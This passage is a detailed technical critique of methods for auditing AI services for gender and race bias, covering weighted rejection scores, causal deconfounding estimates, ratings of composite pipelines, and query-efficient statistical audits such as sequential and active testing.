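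An ordinary test at the 5% level would not have flagged this service. Counting weaker evidence makes the score more sensitive, but it also penalises noise. If a service treats both groups alike but its outputs vary randomly, the test still has a 5% chance of finding a difference at the top level, 30% at the middle one and 40% at the lowest. The service's expected score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.53 per comparison. Over ten comparisons the expected total is 5.3, which is more than a service would get for two differences significant at 95% and none at any level in the other comparisons. A larger sample doesn't lower the expected score, because the false-alarm rates stay the same.

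A service that treats the groups alike and always gives the same sentence the same score does better, with a WRS of exactly 0, because the two groups have identical averages on matched sentences. The measure therefore favours deterministic services over random ones for a reason unrelated to gender. An auditor could correct for this by shuffling the gender labels many times, recomputing the WRS each time and checking whether the real score is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones.

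The WRS can also miss a bias that a paired test would find easily. In the example above, suppose instead that in all 100 pairs the sentence about a woman scores exactly 0.03 below the matching sentence about a man. The t statistic is about 0.5 and the WRS is 0, because the variation between "happy" and "grim" sentences is much larger than the gap. With 10,000 sentences per group, the same service would have a t statistic of 5.3 and a WRS of 2.4. This is a serious weakness on the Equity Evaluation Corpus, where consistent differences were typically small and the matching pairs were available.

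A smaller problem is that the preprint's results may not match its stated weights and confidence levels. Its deliberately biased system has a WRS of 23, but the stated weights add up to 2.4, so ten full rejections would give 24. Weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6 would give 23. The stated weights could also give 23 if one of the ten comparisons narrowly missed the 95% level, but that seems less likely for a system built to be biased. The printed results also seem to count a rejection at "60%" only when the t statistic is at least about 1.3, which corresponds to roughly 80% confidence. If so, a noisy neutral service would score less than 0.53 per comparison in practice.

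Lakkaraju's later slides give the weights as 1, 0.8 and 0.6 but put the middle level at 75%. Scores from different versions of the method can't be compared directly without knowing which levels and weights each calculation used.

### The deconfounding impact estimate

When the emotion words are linked to gender, comparing group averages no longer isolates the service's response to gender. Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta turn to the *backdoor adjustment*, a standard formula in causal inference:

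P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z*), summed over the values *z* of the protected attribute.

"do(*X*)" means that someone sets the emotion word rather than finding it in the data. The formula takes the output for each gender and weights it by that gender's share of the whole dataset. An ordinary average would weight it by that gender's share of the sentences with that word. The pollster in the previous section, who had too few women in the sample, made the same kind of correction.

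The *deconfounding impact estimate* (DIE) is the percentage by which the adjustment changes the result:

DIE = 100 × |adjusted average − unadjusted average| / |unadjusted average|.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, but 90% of the sentences with "happy" are about men. A service scores those sentences 0.8 if they are about a man and 0.4 if they are about a woman.

- Unadjusted average: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76
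- Adjusted average: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60
- DIE: 100 × 0.16/0.76, or about 21%

If the service gave 0.8 to both, the two averages would be equal and the DIE would be 0. So far this is what an auditor would want.

But the DIE also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the service. If only 60% of the "happy" sentences were about men, the same service would have a DIE of about 6%. If the provider reported the same scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.8 became 0.9 and 0.4 became 0.7, the DIE in the original data would fall from 21% to 9%. With two genders, the numerator is the gap between the service's scores for them multiplied by how far the auditor has skewed the data. When the auditor writes the test from scratch, reporting the gap would be simpler.

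Dividing by the unadjusted average causes more trouble. Suppose the service gives 0.1 to the sentences about men and −0.9 to those about women. The unadjusted average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the DIE is undefined even though the service treats women far worse. An average close to zero makes the DIE very large, and sentiment scores centred on zero will often produce such an average.

The preprint's results show how fragile the measure is. With a confounder present, DistilBERT has a DIE of 0 when the researchers round its outputs, but between 72% and 84% when they use the raw scores. Rounding can hide small differences, and a customer who only sees "positive" or "negative" might be satisfied with the 0. The high raw figures are harder to explain. TextBlob reaches 78% on raw scores, but it looks up words in a fixed list, so it should give a "happy" sentence the same score for a man and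 a woman, and the formula should then give a DIE of 0.

One possible explanation is that the calculation pooled several emotion words under one label. If "grim" and "depressing" both count as negative but have different scores, and one appears more often with women, then a neutral service will seem to respond to gender. The adjustment would have to treat each word separately to avoid this. The preprint also gives 128.5% as the biased system's maximum in the gender data, but its own figures imply 134.7%. A customer shouldn't choose between TextBlob and DistilBERT on these numbers.

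The adjustment is more useful when the auditor can't control the inputs, as with the refund complaints. *The Effect of Human v/s Synthetic Test Data and Round-tripping on Assessment* (Lakkaraju, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) applied the rating method to human-written text as well as template sentences. With real messages, the auditor must adjust for the emotion word and for everything else that differs between the groups and affects the score.

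### From scores to ratings

To turn the scores into ratings, the auditor sorts the systems from lowest score to highest and divides the list into a chosen number of levels, with level 1 the best. Lakkaraju's slides illustrate this with four classifiers that predict credit risk, rated on two questions.

| Classifier | Influence of the protected attribute: score | Rating | Influence of another input: score | Rating |
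|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Random scores | 1.6 | 2 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Random forest | 3.9 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Deliberately biased | 4.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 |

The random forest is second worst on one question and best on the other, so a rating means little unless the reader knows which question it is for. The ratings also don't show how far apart the classifiers are. On the protected attribute, the random forest is much closer to the deliberately biased classifier than to logistic regression, but the ratings are evenly spaced.

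Ratings based on WRS depend on which services are compared. Suppose three services have WRS values of 0, 1.4 and 2.4 and receive ratings of 1, 2 and 3. If the first provider withdraws and the auditor adds a service with a score of 12, the remaining two move from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2, although neither has improved. A BS or DSBS rating from the two-step test doesn't have this problem, because the auditor compares each service with a declared distribution and not with its competitors.

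Including a random and a deliberately biased system in every comparison helps somewhat. If a commercial scorer ranks below the biased one, the customer learns something that doesn't depend on which other systems were tested. But the random system is an unreliable reference point because its score varies by chance. On a single comparison with the preprint's stated weights, it has a 60% chance of scoring 0, a 25% chance of scoring 1.4 and a 5% chance of scoring the full 2.4. A service whose score never changes could therefore rank above the random system in one audit and below it in the next. Publishing the gaps and their uncertainty alongside the rating would let customers see when a difference in rank is only noise.

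### The ARC tool

In 2026, Lakkaraju, Valluru and colleagues presented *ARC* (AI Rating through Causality), a web-based tool that applies the method beyond sentiment scoring. A user selects or uploads a dataset, chooses the protected attribute, the input to study and the output, and picks the models to compare. ARC then computes the scores and ratings.

ARC keeps the WRS and adds two measures. *Propensity score matching-based impact estimation* (PIE) serves a similar purpose to the DIE for categorical inputs. It matches cases that had different inputs but similar chances of receiving them, given their protected attributes, and checks how much the matching changes the estimated effect. For continuous inputs such as income, ARC keeps the DIE but estimates it with a statistical model of the output. The *average perturbation effect* (APE) is the average change in output when the input changes.

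Lakkaraju's slides also describe the DIE in a new way, as the change in a *treatment effect*, the difference between the outputs for two inputs. This is an improvement because adding a constant to every score no longer affects the result, since the constant cancels in the subtraction. But a percentage change can still become very large when the effect is close to zero.

The APE needs more careful interpretation than the other measures. A small effect is good when the change is a missing value in a series of share prices, because a minor fault in the data should not alter the forecast much. But a sentiment scorer is useless if changing "happy" to "grim" has only a small effect on its output. As with compensating for skewed input, the auditor has to state the desired response for each task.

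The tool covers four tasks:

| Task | Input under study | Protected attribute | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, on a German dataset | Amount of credit | Age, gender | Both kinds of bias present; logistic regression offered the best balance |
| Sentiment scoring | Emotion word | Gender, race | TextBlob and NRCLex, which scores emotions, were the least biased |
| Recommending research teams for funding calls | Funding call and researcher profiles | Gender | The method that matches profiles by meaning was the most biased |
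| Forecasting share prices | Faults in the data | Company, industry | Two image-based models had less confounding and smaller errors than the baselines |

The sentiment result is weaker than it sounds because the tool compares TextBlob and NRCLex only with the random system and the deliberately biased one, both of which the researchers designed to do badly. In the forecasting task, the "protected attribute" is a company or an industry. It is useful to know that a model predicts pharmaceutical shares worse than technology shares, but this isn't discrimination in the sense that matters for gender or race.

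ARC also lets users weigh bias against accuracy. It plots the models and marks the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on another. This helps because a service can avoid bias by being uninformative. For example, a service that gives every text a score of 0.5 has a WRS of 0. Lakkaraju's slides give a more realistic example from forecasting, in which the language model LLaMA had the lowest WRS on financial data because its forecasts were equally poor across time periods. Gradient boosting, the most reliable method across the datasets, had high WRS values on all of them.

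All of this depends on a causal graph that someone chooses before the analysis. In the credit data, ARC treats age and gender as possible causes of both the amount of credit and the predicted risk. But the purpose of a loan may also affect both. Someone starting a business may need to borrow more than someone buying a television, and a model may rate the business loan as riskier. Adjusting only for age and gender doesn't account for the loan's purpose, so the estimated effect of the amount on predicted risk would still be wrong.

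Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that ARC assumes a predefined graph. They argue that this lets users study well-defined questions without first discovering every causal relationship, and that experts or experiments can refine the graph. This is reasonable for a developer who knows the application, but an outsider auditing a commercial service may not know all the inputs the provider uses. In a 2025 summary of the project, Lakkaraju planned to add a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result.

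A paired-input test needs far fewer assumptions than the causal methods, provided that the two inputs differ only in the protected attribute. It is usually the better choice when the auditor can write the inputs. The causal methods are worth their extra assumptions mainly when the auditor has to work with records of real use, because the auditor can't resend a recorded complaint with only the person's gender changed.

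## Rating services built from other services

Many AI products are *composite services*, in which one service's output is another's input. Srivastava and Rossi give the example of a pipeline that writes a caption for an image and then scores the caption's sentiment. A company choosing among ten captioners and ten sentiment scorers has 100 possible pipelines. If an auditor could work out a pipeline's rating from the ratings of its parts, 20 audits would cover all 100 pipelines. *Rating AI systems for bias to promote trustable applications* proposes the same shortcut for chatbots.

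### The nine combinations

Srivastava and Rossi give these ratings for two services in sequence:

| First service | Second is BS | Second is DSBS | Second is UCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS | any of the three | BS | UCS |
| DSBS | BS | DSBS | UCS |
| UCS | BS | DSBS | UCS |

Only one of the nine cells would require a new test of the whole pipeline. If the second service is UCS, the auditor doesn't need to know the first one's rating.

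Readers can check the table using only the definitions of the ratings. A DSBS service keeps balanced input balanced and skewed input skewed, while a UCS service returns balanced output from both. A BS service skews balanced input, but its response to skewed input is unknown because the two-step test stops after the first failure. For each pair of services, the next table shows the output of the first service and then of the second for both kinds of input.

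| Pair | From balanced input | From skewed input | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS, BS | skewed, then unknown | unknown | any |
| BS, DSBS | skewed, then skewed | not needed | BS |
| BS, UCS | skewed, then balanced | unknown, then balanced | UCS |
| DSBS, BS | balanced, then skewed | not needed | BS |
| DSBS, DSBS | balanced, then balanced | skewed, then skewed | DSBS |
| DSBS, UCS | balanced, then balanced | skewed, then balanced | UCS |
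| UCS, BS | balanced, then skewed | not needed | BS |
| UCS, DSBS | balanced, then balanced | balanced, then balanced | UCS |
| UCS, UCS | balanced, then balanced | balanced, then balanced | UCS |

Eight of the results agree with Srivastava and Rossi's table. The exception is UCS followed by DSBS, which they rate DSBS on the grounds that after a UCS service, the composite "follows the behavior of the second service". But a DSBS service passes on whatever mix it receives, and here its input is always balanced, so the composite should be rated UCS. More generally, adding a DSBS service to either end of a pipeline shouldn't change the rating, and the published table fits that rule in every other case.

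The error makes the pipeline look worse than it is, but it could still mislead a customer who wants a faithful translation. A DSBS rating suggests that the pipeline preserves the text's gender mix, when the first service has already evened it out.

### Two biased services, and small errors that add up

The response model from the section on skewed data shows why two BS services can produce any rating. As before, *a* and *b* are the chances that a "he" and a "she" come out as "he", now numbered by service. If a share *p* of the input pronouns are "he", the share after both services is

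*b*₂ + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)(*b*₁ + (*a*₁ − *b*₁)*p*).

In the following examples, anything from 40% to 60% "he" counts as unbiased. Every service in the table would be BS on its own.

| First service | Second service | "He" out, 10% in | "He" out, 50% in | "He" out, 90% in | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every second "she" to "he" | Does the same | 78% | 88% | 98% | BS |
| Changes every second "she" to "he" | Changes every third "he" to "she" | 37% | 50% | 63% | DSBS |
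| Always writes "he" | Changes every second "he" to "she" | 50% | 50% | 50% | UCS |

In the second row, the first service turns a balanced text into one with 75% "he", and the second removes a third of the uses of "he". The two biases cancel on balanced text, but some of the skew in the other texts remains. In the third row, the first service destroys the gender information and the second happens to restore an even count.

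The model also shows that the other cells are less reliable than they look. Suppose three services each change one "she" in ten to "he". Any one of them turns balanced text into 55% "he", which is within the tolerance. All three in sequence turn it into about 64% "he", so the pipeline is rated BS even though no single service is.

Errors can also improve a rating. Suppose a translator gets the gender wrong 30% of the time in each direction. If 90% of the pronouns in its input are "he", 66% are in its output, so it is rated DSBS. A second translator with the same error rate lowers the share to 56%, so the pair is rated UCS. If auditors published estimates of *a* and *b* along with the ratings, customers could calculate these effects themselves.

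### What the second service receives

The table holds only if the auditor tested the second service on the kind of input that the first one produces. Srivastava and Rossi's round-trip translation is itself a composite service, and it fails this condition with Turkish because the translation back never receives a mix of "he" and "she". Similarly, if a captioner wrote "a person on a bicycle" for most photographs, a scorer's rating from sentences with "he" and "she" would be a poor guide to how the scorer behaves in the pipeline.

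The sentiment score in the captioning example has no gender mix to compare with a baseline, so the auditor has to check whether men and women receive different scores. Two services that each pass a reasonable test can fail this one when combined. Suppose a captioner receives photos of 20 smiling men and 20 smiling women. It gets every gender right, so its counts match the baseline, but it mentions the smile for 15 of the women and only 5 of the men. The scorer gives 0.8 to any caption that mentions a smile and 0.5 to any other, so it passes every paired-input test on gender. The women's average is 0.725 and the men's is 0.575. The captioner's auditor would have to know that a sentiment scorer comes next, and count smiles as well as genders, to catch this gap in advance.

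### Sentiment scorers after a round trip

In 2023, Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how putting a translator before a sentiment scorer changes the scorer's apparent bias. They scored English texts directly, then used Google Translate to turn them into Danish or Spanish and back, and scored them again. They tested TextBlob, DistilBERT and a GRU network, along with the random and deliberately biased reference systems from their earlier work.

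The researchers used template sentences from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and logs from two university chatbots. One chatbot taught 18 people to solve part of a Rubik's Cube, and the other, a student helpdesk, answered questions in 31 conversations. The researchers added a gender signal by putting "Hey boy", "Hey girl" or just "Hey" before each message. In the Rubik's Cube logs, the signal matched the user's stated gender. The helpdesk logs didn't include gender, so the researchers assigned a gender label to each conversation.

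Before any translation, the scorers looked much more biased on the helpdesk logs than on the templates. TextBlob and DistilBERT each had a weighted rejection score (WRS) of 5.9 on the students' messages, compared with 0 on the gender templates without a confounder. These figures understate the contrast, because the WRS adds up over comparisons and the helpdesk logs had only three, while the templates had 15. On the Rubik's Cube users' messages, which had one comparison, the scores were 0 for TextBlob, 0.6 for DistilBERT and 2.4 for the GRU.

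Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that scorers are more biased on human-written text than on templates. They also report more bias on the helpdesk logs than on the Rubik's Cube logs, and suggest that the students' more varied queries may be one reason. But the helpdesk experiment can't separate bias from content, because each conversation has only one label, whereas the templates give each gender the same sentences. If the "Hey girl" conversations happened to contain more complaints, a scorer that ignored gender would still give them lower scores. This is a likely explanation for TextBlob's helpdesk result, since TextBlob showed no gender difference on the templates. Sending every message three times, once with each label, would have isolated the effect of gender.

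The round trips changed the WRS on the helpdesk logs as follows.

| Messages | Scorer | No translation | Through Danish | Through Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's | DistilBERT | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Chatbot's | GRU | 5.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Chatbot's | TextBlob | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Students' | DistilBERT | 5.9 | 5.9 | 4.2* |
| Students' | GRU | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.9* |
| Students' | TextBlob | 5.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

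(The starred figures are recalculated from the study's t statistics, because its printed results for students' messages through Spanish repeat the Danish ones. The calculation uses weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6, which reproduce nearly all the other figures in the table.)

The score fell in eight of the twelve cases, stayed the same in three and rose in one. The largest fall, from 5.9 to 1.9, is the study's headline reduction of 68%.

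On the templates, the round trip tended to raise the WRS. The GRU's score rose from 0.6 to 1.8 through Danish and 5.8 through Spanish, and TextBlob's rose from 0 to 2.6 through Spanish. This is weak evidence because none of the differences behind those higher scores was significant at 95%. The evidence is stronger for templates with first names, where the GRU's score for gender rose from 0 to 4.9 through Danish, and its t statistics for Spanish imply a score of 13.4, with three of the 15 differences significant at 95%.

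A plausible explanation is that translation undoes the matching between templates. Two templates that differ only in the person can come back with different wording, which then affects their scores. This doesn't apply to the helpdesk conversations, which were never matched.

The study also reports that the Spanish round trip increased bias on the Rubik's Cube users' messages, to 4.2 for DistilBERT and 2.9 for the GRU. Those scores are impossible, since a single comparison can add at most 2.4. The underlying t statistics barely changed, staying at 1.33 for DistilBERT and falling from 3.52 to 3.50 for the GRU.

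The study's results on confounding are no more reliable. Three of the researchers labelled the texts by hand as −1, 0 or 1, and the study concludes that these human labels show confounding bias. In one set of templates, the labels for sentences with negative words averaged −1, so essentially every one of these sentences got the lowest label, whatever the person's gender. Adjusting for gender can't change that average, yet the study gives an adjusted average of −0.17 and a deconfounding impact estimate (DIE) of 83%. Elsewhere, the GRU has a DIE of 400%, although its average only moved from −0.02 to 0.06.

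### Choosing a sequence automatically

*Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning* (Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues, 2026) uses similar measures to choose the services in a pipeline. It cites a 2018 paper by Dwork and Ilvento for the point that models that each satisfy a fairness criterion can fail it when combined. The program therefore learns from test runs instead of combining existing ratings.

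For the sentiment pipeline, each run starts with a random batch of messages. The program chooses a translation option (none, Danish or Spanish) and then one of the five scorers. After each choice it receives a reward, which on the helpdesk logs is the negative of the WRS, less a penalty of 0.5 for a translation or 0.1 for a scorer. The program uses *Q-learning*, keeping a table of the total reward it expects from each choice and updating it as it goes. During training it usually makes the choice with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

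On the Rubik's Cube logs, where the reward also penalised the DIE, the program chose TextBlob without translation in 93% of its evaluation runs. Its average reward was −0.50, compared with −2.24 for a rule based only on the next step and −3.50 for random choices. On the helpdesk logs, the one-step rule did slightly better than Q-learning (−0.25 against −0.36). The researchers also redefined the DIE as a plain difference between two treatment effects, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero.

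The rewards in these two tasks included nothing for accuracy, so nothing would have led the program to reject a scorer that gave every message the same score. Because of the costs, a translation is worth including only if it lowers the penalties by more than 0.5. There were only 15 possible pipelines, so the researchers could simply have tested them all.

Automatic search is more useful for long pipelines. A synthetic task with 30 stages and 15 models per stage has about 2 × 10³⁵ possible sequences. On that task, the one-step rule had the best reward (−10.14), followed by the three versions of Q-learning (−11.06 to −11.28) and always using the same fair model (−11.37). In a smaller task with ten stages, the fixed fair model beat one of the Q-learning versions. Q-learning's main advantage was speed. In the larger task, it took about 0.13 milliseconds per decision, compared with 16.57 for the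 one-step rule.

The synthetic task is also a poor test of how bias spreads through a pipeline. As Lakkaraju and colleagues describe it, each stage receives the average output of the models at the previous stage, so choosing a biased model doesn't change what the next model receives. The only link between the choices at different stages is a penalty for switching between the fair and biased families of models.

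### The missing formula

One of the research questions in Lakkaraju's 2026 dissertation is how to calculate a composite's rating from the ratings of its parts, which a 2025 summary of the project had listed as future work. In the defence slides, Lakkaraju gives the goal as estimating robustness without rerunning full end-to-end tests, and presents the round-trip study and the planning experiments as the answer. But neither provides a formula for combining two published scores. The round-trip study tested complete pipelines, and the planner requires the models' outputs on test data.

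The slides include one planning experiment that rewards accuracy. It builds a chatbot for questions about HIV from three stages (paraphrasing, answering and summarising), with three options for each. The test data has 1,800 rows, in which names and pronouns suggest the user's race and gender. The program chose a rule-based chatbot with no paraphrasing or summary in 99.992% of cases. The experiment measured accuracy by similarity to a fixed reference answer, which probably favours a chatbot with prepared answers over a language model that words its own.

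An additional slide includes the question of whether a function could turn two component scores into a composite score. It also includes a simpler version, a table with one row for each of the four pairings of biased and unbiased components and symbols where the results would go. No fixed set of results could be right for every pipeline, because the biases of two services can cancel out, and the captioner and scorer above would both count as unbiased even though their pipeline favours women. Component ratings can still help a developer narrow down the candidates, but the developer needs to test the whole pipeline before making a final choice.

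## Estimating group gaps with a limited number of queries

For services that make decisions about people, such as tools that screen job applicants, auditors often draw their test cases from a fixed pool of real records. They send a random sample to the service and compare the decisions for two groups. The fewer queries this takes, the more services, groups and pipelines an auditor can test.

### The parity gap and its standard error

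If the auditor observes rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ cases, the estimated demographic parity gap is p₁ − p₂, and its standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Suppose an auditor sends applications from 500 men and 500 women, and the service shortlists 225 of the men and 150 of the women. The shortlisting rates are 0.45 and 0.30, so the gap is 0.15. The standard error is √(0.2475/500 + 0.21/500), or about 0.030. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.09 to 0.21. The whole interval lies above a tolerance of 0.05, so the service fails.

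If the service had shortlisted 200 men and 160 women, the gap would be 0.08, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.14. The auditor could say that the service favours men, but not that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

The split between the groups matters as much as the total. With 900 men and 100 women, the standard error in the first example rises from 0.030 to 0.049 because the women's rate is much less certain. An auditor who draws at random from a pool that is 90% men will get roughly this split, so drawing from each group separately is better. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives formulas for planning such audits and describes the resulting sample sizes as rough approximations.

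The auditor also has to decide whether the verdict is about the pool or about everyone the service will ever judge. For the pool alone, the error shrinks as the auditor queries a larger share of it. If the pool has 2,000 people in each group, querying 500 from each gives a standard error of 0.026 instead of 0.030, and querying all of them gives zero. For future applicants, the original formula still applies, but only if the pool resembles them.

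### True-positive rates and rankings

Unlike the parity gap, the *true-positive-rate gap* compares only the people who should have received the favourable output. For a screening service, it is the difference between the share of suitable men who are shortlisted and the share of suitable women who are. The service's outputs don't show who was suitable, so the auditor needs another source, perhaps later job performance. If managers rate women's performance unfairly, their ratings will bias the audit.

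This gap is also harder to estimate. Suppose 100 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women are suitable, and the service shortlists 80 of the suitable men and 70 of the suitable women. The gap is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.061, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.22, and the auditor still can't rule out chance after 1,000 queries. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, therefore uses the number of positive cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size.

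Comparisons between groups can rest on very few cases. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true-positive rates by race uses 43 hospital encounters in one group and 31 in the other. If both rates were near 50%, the standard error of the gap would be about 12 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be due to chance. This calculation understates the uncertainty because the encounters came from only 38 and 24 patients, and visits by the same patient are not independent.

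A service can have a small parity gap and a large true-positive-rate gap. Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained neural networks on a US dataset called Adult to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One network, constrained to give men and women similar rates of positive predictions, had a parity gap of 0.004 and a true-positive-rate gap of 0.323. Another, with a looser constraint, had a parity gap of 0.142 and a true-positive-rate gap of 0.021. At a tolerance of 0.05, the first network passes only the parity audit and the second passes only the true-positive-rate audit, so the auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results.

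When a service returns scores, the auditor can also measure how well it ranks people. The *AUC* of a group is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case from the same group. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of 0.5. The *AUC gap* is the difference between two groups' AUCs.

| Group | Scores of suitable applicants | Scores of unsuitable applicants | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
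|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Women | 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.4 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

Here the gap is 0.33, and the service is no better than chance at telling suitable women from unsuitable ones. In a realistic audit with 100 suitable and 400 unsuitable people per group and AUCs near 0.8, the standard error of the gap is about 0.04 by a standard approximation.

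The AUC gap doesn't depend on where the customer sets the cutoff for a shortlist, but it can miss a serious bias. If a service subtracted 0.3 from every woman's score, the women's order and AUC would stay the same, but far fewer women would reach a given cutoff. An auditor who reports the AUC gap should therefore also report the parity gap or the true-positive-rate gap at a realistic cutoff.

### Checking the results as they arrive

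An auditor who pays for each query would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But repeating an ordinary significance test as the data come in produces too many false alarms, because the test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only for a single check. Suppose a service has no gap. If the auditor checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%, because each check adds another chance of error. With 100 checks it is about 37%, and it approaches 100% if the auditor keeps querying and checking indefinitely.

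A *sequential likelihood-ratio test* deals with repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence. After each answer, the auditor finds the pair of group rates that best fits the data among all pairs that exceed the tolerance, and the pair that fits best among those within it. The test statistic is

Λ = log( likelihood of the best violating pair / likelihood of the best compliant pair ).

The auditor stops when Λ crosses a boundary. Pitsiorlas and colleagues used log((1 − β)/α) as the boundary for a violation and log(β/(1 − α)) for compliance, where α is the nominal chance of a false accusation and β that of a missed violation. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56. The auditor fails the service once the data are at least 16 times as likely under a violation as under compliance, and passes it once they are at least 4.75 times as likely under compliance as under a violation.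 Between the boundaries, the auditor sends another query. If the query budget runs out before Λ crosses either boundary, the audit is inconclusive.

Why this works is clearest with only two possible gaps, such as exactly 0.05 and exactly 0.15. If the true gap is 0.05, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.15 has an average of 1 after any number of queries. Such a ratio rarely becomes large, and the probability that it ever reaches 16 is at most 1/16, or about 6%, however often the auditor checks it. The guarantee doesn't carry over exactly to a real audit, where each hypothesis covers a range of gaps and the auditor picks the best-fitting one. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat their boundaries as working rules and don't claim exact error rates.

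In large samples, the rule amounts to failing a service once its observed gap is about 2.4 standard errors above the tolerance, and passing it once the gap is about 1.8 standard errors below. If the service in the first example kept shortlisting 45% of men and 30% of women, the auditor could stop after about 260 queries per group instead of 500.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset and Californian records from the American Community Survey (ACS), with a tolerance of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries. They compared auditors who see only decisions, those who see scores, and those who see *logits*, the raw numbers that a model converts into scores between 0 and 1. These are the average numbers of queries used to estimate the parity gap over 20 runs.

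| Data and model | True parity gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, longer training | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, brief training | 0.089 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult, longer training | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, brief training | 0.171 | 215 | 114 | 75 |

Access to scores halved the number of queries needed on Adult but barely reduced it on ACS, where only logits made a large difference. The gap's distance from the tolerance mattered more than the type of access. An auditor who saw only decisions needed about a tenth as many queries on Adult as on ACS, because the gaps on Adult were nearly twice as large.

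Audits that use scores or logits save queries, but they aren't fully comparable with audits of decisions because they compare the groups' average scores or logits. Suppose a service gives every man 0.51 and every woman 0.49, with a cutoff of 0.50. The gap in average scores is 0.02, while the gap in decisions is 1. Scores are useful for a quick check, but an auditor who wants to accuse a provider of unequal decisions should count decisions.

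Stopping early also made the audits less conclusive. On ACS, the decision-only auditor reached the right verdict in 70% to 75% of runs and no verdict in the rest. An auditor who always used 4,000 queries was right in 95% to 100%.

The results for true-positive rates were worse. On Adult, where the gaps were 0.075 and 0.082, the decision-only auditor reached the right verdict in only 20% and 30% of runs and was otherwise inconclusive. Scores and logits didn't reliably help. The fixed-size audit was guaranteed to be right because it queried all 3,362 positive cases in the pool, which define the true gap. On ACS, where both gaps were within the tolerance, scores cut the average number of queries by more than half, from 2,711 to 1,060 for one model and from 1,257 to 550 for the other. Logits increased the number of queries and usually left the audit inconclusive.

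### Letting the answers choose the next query

*Active auditing* saves queries by using earlier answers to choose the next one. Suppose an auditor knows that a service shortlists everyone above some level of experience, but not the level itself. The pool has 1,000 applicants, sorted by experience. If the service shortlists the applicant in the middle, it must also shortlist everyone with more experience, so one query settles half the pool. Repeating this on the remaining applicants settles the whole pool in about ten queries. The auditor can then calculate the pool's gap exactly, whereas ten random queries without that knowledge would reveal very little.

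The general method works as follows.

1. The auditor queries a small starting sample.
2. Among all the models that agree with the answers so far, the auditor finds the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between them.
3. The auditor queries the cases on which those two models disagree most.
4. The auditor repeats the last two steps until the two gaps are close together, then reports the midpoint.

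Hartmann and colleagues adapted this to language models and the AUC gap. Nobody can search every model a commercial provider might be running, so the researchers used the much smaller BERT as a stand-in. They trained one copy to have the largest possible gap and another the smallest, while keeping both within 0.01 of the scores the service had returned.

They ran two audits, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts. In the first, a hate-speech detector scored comments from news sites. The researchers had built the detector and given it an AUC gap of about 0.14 by corrupting its training labels, mostly on comments about Black people. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini read short biographies and judged whether each person was a professor, and the gap between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to fall below each target.

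| Method | Comments, error 0.02 | Comments, error 0.05 | Biographies, error 0.02 | Biographies, error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active auditing | 144 | 80 | 340 | 148 |
| Stand-in models, no active choice of queries | 457 | 137 | 512 | 210 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 452 | 1,748 | 212 |
| Sampling that favours uncertain scores | 8,436 | 932 | 5,396 | 356 |

(Stratified sampling keeps the groups in the same proportions as in the pool.)

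The main result is a 41-fold reduction in queries, from 5,956 to 144. Most of it comes from the stand-in models. Fitting them to a stratified sample reduces the number of queries to 457, a factor of 13, and choosing which queries to send adds a factor of about three. The comments were also a favourable case, because the detector was itself a version of BERT and the stand-ins could imitate it closely.

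The biographies are a more realistic test, and there the number of queries needed to meet the stricter target fell about fivefold. Meeting the looser target means little, because the true gap was below 0.05 and an auditor could have met the target by guessing zero without sending any queries.

A more serious problem is that the method can be overconfident. The range between the two stand-ins contained the true gap in 95% of rounds on the comments but only 33% on the biographies, although there it missed by just 0.01 on average. Hartmann and colleagues say the range should not count as a guarantee when the stand-in and the service have different architectures. That is the usual situation with a commercial service. A cautious auditor could use active queries to find a likely gap and then confirm it on a fresh random sample, for which the ordinary standard error holds.

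The method also needs a pool of examples with known groups and true labels, and a full run took roughly four to six hours on a graphics processor. For a cheap service, that computing could cost more than the queries it saves. The method makes more sense when a provider limits the number of queries or charges a lot for them.

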